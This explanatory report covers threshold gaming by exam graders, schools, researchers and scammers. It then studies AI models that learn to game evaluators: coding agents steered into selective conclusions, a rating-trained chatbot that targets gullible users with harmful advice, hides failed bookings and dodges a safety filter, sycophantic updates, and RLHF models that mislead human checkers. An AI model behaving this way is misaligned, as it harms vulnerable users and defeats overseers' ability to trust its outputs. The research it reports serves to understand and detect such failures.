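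To measure bunching, they had to estimate how many exams would have received each score if nobody had been aiming at the cutoffs. They fitted a smooth curve (a sixth-degree polynomial) to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near 55 and 65, and used the curve to fill in the gaps. Two quantities then describe the bunching at a cutoff:

missing mass = exams the curve predicts just below the cutoff − exams actually there
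excess mass = exams actually at or just above the cutoff − exams the curve predicts there

The surplus of scores just above the cutoffs was about equal to the shortage just below, as it should be if graders moved exams from one side to the other. Dee and colleagues averaged the two to reduce error. They estimate that graders lifted about 6% of all core exams over a cutoff, and 44% of the exams that would otherwise have fallen just short. Andrews (2016) reports that, in the team's original analysis, students who took the history exam were 14 times as likely to get a 65 as a 64.

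Studies of bunching usually have to guess how far from the threshold people will move results. Dee and colleagues could take this range from the grading rules, which required different teachers to regrade math and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. They also tried wider ranges and found no significant manipulation at the extra scores.

The students can't have caused the pattern by aiming for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. Rounding can also create spikes by converting two raw totals to the same final score. On one biology exam, 1,820 students scored 77, compared with 915 at 76 and 917 at 78, because two raw totals converted to 77. Dee and colleagues corrected for this before estimating the bunching.

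Honest correction of mistakes, the purpose of the second grading, doesn't seem to explain the bunching. It would lower some scores and raise others past the cutoff by varying amounts, but in math and science almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more essay point typically adds four points to the final score, so honest correction would have moved some exams from 60 to 64 and partly offset the shortage of scores at 64. Yet that shortage was, if anything, larger than at 61 to 63. Graders seem to have made the smallest change that would produce a pass, and to have done so less often when a pass required two changes.

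The strongest evidence that graders, rather than students, caused the bunching comes from two reforms. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading at central locations, and manipulation disappeared. If students had been working just hard enough to pass, changing the graders should not have removed the bunching.

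Many of the teachers who graded the exams probably wanted to spare students the consequences of failing, as Dee and colleagues conclude. Teachers manipulated 60% of near misses before the federal and city accountability systems began, and 42% afterwards. In an experiment that offered schools bonuses partly based on Regents results, the rate was 41% in the schools that could earn a bonus and 44% in the others.

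Graders lifted some scores over a cutoff although the students' work had not changed, so a higher score did not mean that the student knew more. Having a score lifted raised a student's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the exams for an advanced diploma by 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material. In this report's terms, the graders misled everyone who relied on the scores.

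### Schools that choose whom to teach

A school can also raise its pass rate by real teaching, if it concentrates on pupils near the cutoff. Suppose extra tutoring raises a pupil's expected score by half a standard deviation of the chance variation in a single test score. A pupil whose expected score was a quarter of a standard deviation below the cutoff goes from a 40% chance of passing to 60%. The chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6% for a pupil three standard deviations below, and from 98% to 99% for one two above. All three might learn the same amount, but a school that cares only about its pass rate would tutor the first.

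*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. The city began judging schools on test results in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which rewards schools for the number of pupils who reach a proficiency standard, took effect there in 2002. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time across groups. After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range. Pupils at the bottom did not gain, and the evidence for those at the top was mixed.

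In their slides, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press account of an instruction to "cross off the kids who would never pass". The speaker also describes crossing off the pupils who would pass if tested the next day.

Selection by the evaluator can't easily explain the Chicago results, because everyone took the test and the results concern whose scores rose. But schools can sometimes influence who takes a test, and Dee and colleagues cite evidence that some did under accountability programs. Rounding is also unlikely to explain gains across the whole middle of the range. A more serious alternative is that pupils in the middle benefit most from extra teaching, wherever the cutoff is. This can be partly tested because the standard differed between grades and years. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from the results for fifth and sixth graders that the choice of standard determines how much time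 teachers devote to pupils of different abilities.

Schools in Chicago therefore put more honest effort into pupils near the cutoff. The evidence that they gave up on the weakest pupils is stronger than the evidence that they stopped helping pupils who were sure to pass.

### Researchers and statistical significance

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were really no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This usually corresponds to a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 1.96. Some fields also use a weaker threshold of p = 0.10, or z = 1.65. A researcher who tries different analyses until one crosses the threshold is p-hacking.

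A caliper test can detect bunching by counting results in narrow bands on either side of a threshold. If the underlying distribution is smooth, the two counts should be similar. Another method compares the whole distribution with the one expected without p-hacking or selective publication, much as Dee and colleagues did with exam scores. In 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018, test statistics were unusually scarce just below the significance thresholds and unusually common just above.

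The amount of bunching depended on the research method. Marginally significant results were 7 to 10% more common in studies using instrumental variables than in randomized trials and regression discontinuity studies. Instrumental variables studies look for an outside influence that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way, and regression discontinuity studies compare cases just on either side of a cutoff. The evidence of bunching was weaker for difference-in-differences studies.

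More bunching doesn't necessarily mean more p-hacking. The research-methods blog Data Colada distinguishes slow p-hacking, in which each new analysis changes the p-value slightly, from fast p-hacking, in which it can change a lot. Adding control variables one at a time is usually slow, so a researcher who stops at the first significant result will often end up just below 0.05. Testing a different pair of experimental conditions each time is fast, and the first significant result can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. In the blog's simulations, both kinds raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking caused bunching.

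With fast p-hacking, seven independent attempts to find a nonexistent effect succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Data Colada suspects that fast p-hacking is more common in experiments, though it calls this an open question. If so, randomized trials could look cleaner than instrumental-variable studies without being more trustworthy. The same problem affects any search for bunching in an optimizer's work. An optimizer that improves its work in small steps will end up near the threshold, while one that makes large random changes can exploit the threshold just as much without leaving a cluster.

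Journals might produce the bunching by rejecting results that aren't significant. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues tested this in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, using manuscripts submitted to a journal. The bunching was already there in the initial submissions. Editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without sending them to reviewers, while reviewers favoured significant results. Overall, peer review had little effect on the distribution, so selection by the journal can't be the whole explanation. Authors may still have targeted the threshold by not submitting insignificant results, rather than by changing any analysis.

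Careful planning would not produce a jump in z-statistics at 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. A researcher who chooses a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that level should expect a z-statistic of about 2.8, and results would spread smoothly around that value. Collecting more data after a near miss could produce a jump, but it also increases the false positive rate unless the researcher adjusts for testing the data more than once.

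Rounding causes more trouble here than in the exam data. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, just above the threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Analysts can replace the digits lost to rounding with random ones and check whether the bunching remains. Rounding alone could explain the differences between research methods only if users of some methods rounded more coarsely than users of others.

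### Language models as researchers

Coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, now make the same analytical choices. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% had adopted such agents for their work. In several experiments, whether agents searched for a desired result depended heavily on their instructions.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate but let it choose the method. Some agents received neutral instructions, and others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two further groups were told to look for supporting evidence, and the stronger version of this instruction openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported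 the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the p-hacking version than under the most sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

The requests for support also clearly lowered the p-values in two of the three datasets. This shows steering toward significance, but it doesn't show that p-values cluster just below 0.05. A separate model audited every run and rejected 57% of those with the strongest request, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the differences without removing them.

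Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent did 20 runs under each of three instructions. The table shows how many runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
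|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Agent told that it believes the hypothesis | 5 | 4 |
| Agent told to select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

Only Claude Code's jump to 18 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Its estimates barely changed, however. The share that was significant in the expected direction went from 19% to 26%, with overlapping margins of error. The agent instead changed the rule it used to turn many estimates into one conclusion. Under neutral instructions, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule from its own plan, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant. Under the instruction to select, only two did. Like the Regents graders, the agent controlled the verdict and changed it rather than the underlying work.

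In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief had a larger effect. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent had to try 100 statistical models in ten rounds and report one. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, diverged with each round, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. On immigration, the gap between their estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

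The two studies used different models and different measures. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one estimate it picked from a required set of 100. A belief may have little effect until an agent must choose among many results.

The agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment didn't stop at the significance threshold, at least on average. If both sides had stopped as soon as they had a significant result in their preferred direction, their z-statistics would have differed by about 3.9. The average difference on immigration was actually 5.7, although a few extreme results could have raised it.

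A model can also report a false discovery without targeting a threshold. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a model that noticed outliers in a dataset, applied ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported an effect that wasn't there. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this inability to find the truth from letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. The person using the model may be the one who p-hacks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who reword a prompt or adjust a model's settings until the result is significant.

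*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can reset an agent and rerun it on resampled data, which they can't do with a human analyst. If they remove every real effect from the data, an agent that analyses it properly should find a significant result about 5% of the time. A higher rate would reveal a problem, and researchers could use the agent's logs to tell whether it had searched for a significant result or chosen a bad test.

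### From human thresholds to trained models

In all three human cases, people mainly tried to get weak results over a threshold. Graders raised failing scores, schools taught pupils close to passing, and researchers looked for analyses that made weak results significant. None of the cases shows a capable producer reducing good work until it only just passes, as a drift toward the lowest acceptable quality would require. The Chicago study comes closest, but its evidence on the strongest pupils is mixed.

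The people in these cases also knew where the threshold was and had a reason to care about it, whereas a model in training receives only rewards. The experiments with coding agents don't show what a model would learn from a reward that depended on a p-value, because they varied the instructions and did not reward significance. Claude Code's 18 favourable verdicts show that it followed an instruction to be selective.

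A direct test would be to train two copies of a model to analyse data, rewarding one for p-values below 0.05 and the other for p-values below 0.01. If the copies learned to stop at the threshold, each should produce a cluster of p-values just below its own threshold, and that cluster should be larger than the one among the untrained model's passing results.

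## Why aim at the most lenient evaluators, and do language models learn to?

An optimizer gains by aiming at lenient evaluators when it loses something by approaching strict ones and can tell the two apart. Email scammers, the best-known example, waste every hour they spend on someone who will never pay. In simulations, language models trained on user ratings learned to select users in a similar way, giving bad advice mainly to those who would reward it. Evidence from deployed chatbots shows that user ratings can push a model toward flattery, but not that a model has singled out particular users.

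### Whom should a scammer pursue?

Herley starts with a population of N people. A share d of them are viable targets, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them, and Herley calls d the victim density. Each viable target yields a net gain G. Pursuing anyone else wastes C, the cost of a follow-up such as a long exchange of emails and phone calls. The scammer can't see who is viable, but can score people on visible clues and pursue everyone above a cut-off. If T is the share of viable people the scammer pursues, and F is the share of everyone else, the expected profit is

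N × [d T G − (1 − d) F C].

A scammer who has no clues about which people are viable targets does best by pursuing either everyone or no one. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d, the share of people who are viable, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the net gain from a viable target and C is the loss from pursuing anyone else. If 1% of people are viable, G must be more than 99 times C.

With clues, the scammer can move along an ROC curve, which here plots T against F. A lower cut-off finds more victims but wastes more follow-ups. Each unit of T brings in dG, and each unit of F costs (1 − d)C. The scammer should keep lowering the cut-off until the next few victims bring in only as much as the extra follow-ups cost, which happens where the curve has a slope of

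((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

The slope at a given cut-off is the share of viable people with that score divided by the share of other people with it. If the required slope is 11, the scammer should ignore anyone whose score is less than 11 times as common among viable people as among others.

In Herley's main example, G is nine times C, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.9. If one person in ten is viable, the required slope is 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the scammer pursues 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the rest. If only one in 100 is viable, the required slope rises to 99 × 1/9 = 11, and the scammer pursues 34% of viable people and 1.3% of the rest. A tenfold drop in the density of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

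The scammer in this example gives up two thirds of the people who would have paid. With the old cut-off, the scammer would find most of them but, at the lower density, would lose about 0.11C per person in the population. The stricter cut-off earns about 0.02C per person, compared with 0.57C when one person in ten was viable.

For the same reason, many small groups of victims are worth much less to a scammer than one large group. Suppose the viable 1% are split equally among 20 different scams instead of all falling for the same one. Each scam then has a twentieth of the density, so the required slope is at least 220. The scammer pursues about 2% of viable people, down from 34%, and the total number of victims falls 17-fold, even though people are no more careful and the scammer's clues are as good as before.

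Herley gives two reasons why real scammers should be even choosier. The first is the risk of a long run without a victim. If G is 1,000 times C, a scammer at the best cut-off finds about one victim per 1,000 follow-ups, and has a 37% chance of finding none in the first 1,000. At $20 per follow-up, that scammer would lose $20,000. With a density of one in 10,000, the best slope would be about 10, but a scammer who can't afford to go more than 20 follow-ups between victims needs a slope of about 500. The second reason is that the scammer must learn from past victims which clues matter, and has few to learn from when victims are rare.

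### Why an implausible email can pay

Sending the first email of an advance-fee scam costs almost nothing, but handling the replies takes much more work. If the scammer answers nearly everyone who replies, the wording of the email is the main way to control who gets a follow-up. A story about a stolen fortune in Nigeria puts off anyone who has seen one before, searches for it online or asks a sensible friend. The few who still reply are more likely to send money. Herley therefore argues that the email's main purpose is to repel people who won't send money, and that a more believable one would attract more victims but make less profit.

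In an invented example, a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable victims worth $1,000 each. A plausible email gets replies from 80 viable victims and 10,000 other people, while an implausible one gets replies from 30 viable victims and 500 others.

| Email | Victims | Wasted follow-ups | Profit at $10 per follow-up | Profit at $1 per follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 10,000 | −$20,000 | $70,000 |
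| Implausible | 30 | 500 | $25,000 | $29,500 |

At $10 per follow-up, only the implausible email makes money. If each follow-up costs less than about $5.26, the plausible email earns more, because the scammer can afford to answer people who will eventually back out. Herley's explanation therefore depends on follow-up being expensive.

### Do real scammers behave this way?

Herley's evidence about the emails themselves is weak. In an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and 34% named another West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that these figures show which emails scammers send, not which ones succeed. Beginners could be sending most of the Nigerian emails and earning little from them, while a smaller number of emails with other stories bring in more.

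The post also offers two simpler explanations. Scammers may copy friends and relatives who succeeded earlier, which would explain why so many of the emails name Nigeria's neighbours. Nigeria may also be a practical base, because some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a scammer can stage a meeting with a fake minister more easily there than in Romania. A better test would look for scammers who work elsewhere and falsely claim to be in Nigeria, although the post notes that even they might have other reasons for the claim.

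Few measurements exist that could settle the matter. Jakobsson and Choo complained in *Are Nigerian Scams From Nigeria?* that "almost nothing is known" about these scams, while researchers had made progress in understanding phishing and malware.

Scammers have also moved away from implausible emails. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (Jakobsson, 2015) reported that Nigerian scams were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and increased their yield. In slides on the same work, Jakobsson classed 6% of people's answers about a traditional Nigerian scam as naive, compared with 56% for a targeted scam with a complex structure. These answers measure judgment rather than money lost, but they suggest how many potential victims scammers miss by sending the traditional email.

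Targeted scams are consistent with Herley's model. A scammer who researches people before writing to them has better clues, so the scammer no longer needs the email to sort them. But targeted scams show that absurdity was at most one way to find lenient people, and perhaps a poor one.

In a month-long trial, an automated system posed as a victim in emails to fraudsters. It either sent generic replies or wrote as one of four invented characters, assigned at random: a kind elderly widow, a naive young person, a rude middle-aged man or a business professional. It held conversations with 296 fraudsters, who sent 1,416 replies. The four characters were about equally likely to get a first reply, but only the widow kept fraudsters talking significantly longer than the generic replies did.

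This fits a scammer who spends more effort on people who seem easy to persuade. But the widow was also trusting, poor and bad with technology, so the trial can't show which of these clues mattered. It shows whom fraudsters persist with, but is little evidence of why they word their first emails as they do. Herley recommends automated replies like these as a defence, because fake victims lower the density of real ones. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts successful scams 45-fold.

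### What happens when follow-up gets cheaper?

Language models can now do much of the follow-up. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. It reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims, and five people who had been scammed.

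These interviews are better evidence of selection than the wording of Nigerian emails. In the first few conversations, workers had to find out a person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue, based on whether the person had money and showed signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness. They filtered early because building trust takes so much labour. The scammers did this filtering through conversation rather than with an absurd story, and their first messages were quite believable, often a text apparently sent to the wrong number.

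In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, almost entirely by text. Gressel and colleagues report that such operations already use language models widely. They also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 participants each chatted with a person and a language model, believing both to be human. Participants trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. The size of that gap is uncertain with so few participants, and complying with a request in a study is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

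Under Herley's formula, cheaper follow-up should make scammers less selective, so more of their messages should reach people who would never have answered the Nigerian email. The required slope is proportional to C, so a tenfold fall in cost almost exactly cancels a tenfold fall in density. In the example with one viable person in 100, a tenfold fall in cost would raise the share of viable people the scammer pursues from 34% to 80%, and the share of everyone else from 1.3% to 17%. If language models are also more persuasive, more people become viable and the required slope falls further.

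The interviews show how much labour could be automated, but they don't test this prediction. A test would compare one operation's filtering rules before and after it automated the conversations. If the workers used to drop anyone without savings and the software keeps talking to such people, that would support the model.

### How far does the comparison with scammers go?

A scammer and a model trained on ratings both do better if they can recognize who will accept poor work, and both lose out when they misjudge this. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

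Herley argues that the Nigerian email is effective because most readers reject it. By contrast, most evaluators accept work that just meets a typical evaluator's threshold, so Herley's model gives no reason to expect an optimizer to stop there. The model does explain why an optimizer might look for unusual evaluators and ignore the rest.

Rejection also affects scammers and language models differently. A scammer loses nothing when someone deletes the email, but loses money following up with a careful person who replies. A model in training has no follow-up costs and loses reward whenever a user dislikes its answer, so it would gain nothing by driving careful users away with absurd answers.

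The scammer in Herley's model sends everyone the same email, so wording that suits gullible readers puts off everyone else. A chatbot can give each user a different answer, so if it recognizes the lenient users, it can give them bad answers without losing the approval of the others.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings produces this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by other language models. They used four kinds of conversation:

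- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful habit or urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and some wanted encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, hotel or restaurant for the user. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.
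- In political conversations, users asked for the chatbot's opinion in words that hinted at their own.

After each conversation, a simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The cutoff for the top sixteenth rises as the ratings rise, so the model had no fixed level at which it could stop. The experiment therefore tests whether models target lenient evaluators, but not whether they do only the minimum.

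When all the users gave high ratings to harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users exploitable. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot's memory feature stores. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

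One comparison used two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. Both sent the same message, and the notes about them differed only in the character traits listed. The model helped the one who was open to feedback look for the causes of his anger, but it told the one who believed the chatbot was infallible to shout more often.

The average ratings show why the model had to be selective:

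| Model | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained only on exploitable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

If 2% of users are exploitable, the model that encourages everyone would average a rating of 1.6 across all users, compared with 6.7 before training. The selective model averages 7.1. Most of its gain comes from the other 98% of users, whose ratings rose slightly, but each exploitable user's rating rose far more.

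We can apply Herley's rule to these ratings. Encouraging an exploitable user gains about 4.3 points, and encouraging anyone else loses about 5.4. Encouragement therefore raises the expected rating only if the user is more than 55% likely to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, the required slope is 49 × 5.4/4.3, or about 61, which means the model needs a clue that is 61 times as common among exploitable users as among others. A note that the user believes everything the chatbot says could easily be that strong.

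Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues, with half the users exploitable. In one version, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the exploitable users even faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, so the clue didn't need to relate to vulnerability. In two harder versions, the model had no notes and the users' first messages differed only subtly or not at all, so it had to learn to tell users apart by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

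Those two rates correspond to a sensitivity of about d' = 1.5. With clues that weak and only 2% of users exploitable, the same rule implies that the best strategy would exploit only 2.5% of the exploitable users. This rough calculation assumes normally distributed clues and the ratings in the table. It suggests that the 2% result depends heavily on how clearly the notes identified the exploitable users. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on how common such users are.

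A chatbot company may learn these clues more easily than a scammer. Herley's scammer sees too few victims to learn what they have in common. If 2% of a chatbot's 500 million weekly users were exploitable, training could use conversations with ten million exploitable people.

### Why tests and filters missed it

Selective behaviour is hard to detect with tests that don't vary the user. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two standard tests of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 before training (higher is worse). None of the test questions came with notes describing a gullible user, so nothing in them would prompt the model to behave differently.

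Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made this problem worse. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the test scores to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, so the model looked safer than it had before any training on ratings.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

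In the booking conversations, the filter changed the kind of deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie the filter could detect, and began talking users out of booking. For example, when the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without ever mentioning the error. The user still gave a good rating, and the conversation passed the filter.

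The filter added a second acceptance threshold. An answer now needed the judge's approval as well as a high rating from the user, and the model found answers that got both. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter failed for another reason. It removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model still behaved harmfully, probably because slightly indulgent answers passed the filter and got higher ratings than firmer ones. Training on those differences could teach the model that more indulgence is better, and so to go further than any example it had seen. The filter checked only the training examples, so it couldn't stop the model from giving such answers later.

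Gressel and colleagues found a related weakness in commercial content filters, which flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. Friendly messages look harmless one at a time, and the harm depends on who receives them and what comes next.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are artificial. The booking tools failed every time, and risky choices in the advice conversations always turned out well. The exploitable users were also very consistent, giving high ratings only when the chatbot supported what they wanted to do. A real person might welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. Less consistent ratings would make exploitable users harder to learn from.

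The simulation also produced a rating for every conversation, whereas most real users never rate anything, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The simulated ratings came immediately, so they couldn't reflect regret a week later. Immediate ratings model a thumbs-up button reasonably well, but they leave out people who stop using a chatbot after bad advice.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users give ratings like these. This is plausible, and the 2% experiment supports it under favourable conditions. It is still unclear how many such users exist and how well a chatbot could recognize them from an ordinary conversation. Paid annotators should be harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

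### What happened when companies used real ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

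OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update had done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small user trial, on measures that included thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

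The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the company had added to training. If training had taught the model to win approval with flattery, that would have looked like an improvement in the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, and their doubts were justified.

This episode shows that a model can become more sycophantic after training on real ratings, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. The episode also provides little evidence of targeting, because the flattery was widespread enough for the company to notice within two days. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI did report that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, which is what targeting would look like,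 but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction was given alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

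Hearts are some evidence of satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. But both versions trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without them, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Han and colleagues also found that too much weight on hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users were especially generous with hearts when closing a conversation on a friendly note, so the model learned to produce friendly goodbyes.

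Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. If the test started from that rate, a 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The users who gave hearts influenced how the chatbot answered everyone, including the many users who never react. In the study by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the model changed its behaviour mainly for the users who rewarded it.

Meta's results don't show whether its chatbot also learned to treat generous users differently. Comparing the answers that different users received wouldn't settle the question, because people who give many hearts may ask for different things, such as companionship rather than help with a spreadsheet. For a better test, researchers could send the same message many times, change only the stored notes about the user, and have experts grade the answers without seeing those notes. If the answers were worse when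 the notes described a generous rater, and the model showed no such difference before it was trained on ratings, that training would have taught it to target lenient users.

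## Does training on human judgment produce work that passes without being better?

Training on human judgment can produce work that passes more often without being better, especially when the evaluator can't check the work. In the main experiment on this question, people approved more of a model's outputs after training, but accuracy barely improved, and almost all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Critics later showed that part of this result came from a setup that gave the model little chance of learning to be right. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to mislead people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training does so.

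The earliest well-known case dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. A robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### The experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted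 as correct only if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers to this kind of question. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 to any other. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves.

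People then judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per dataset, from both before and after training. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct judgments, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

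| Setting | Approval | Evaluator error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The main increases in false acceptance, which the paper's abstract gives as 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong output. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

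Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

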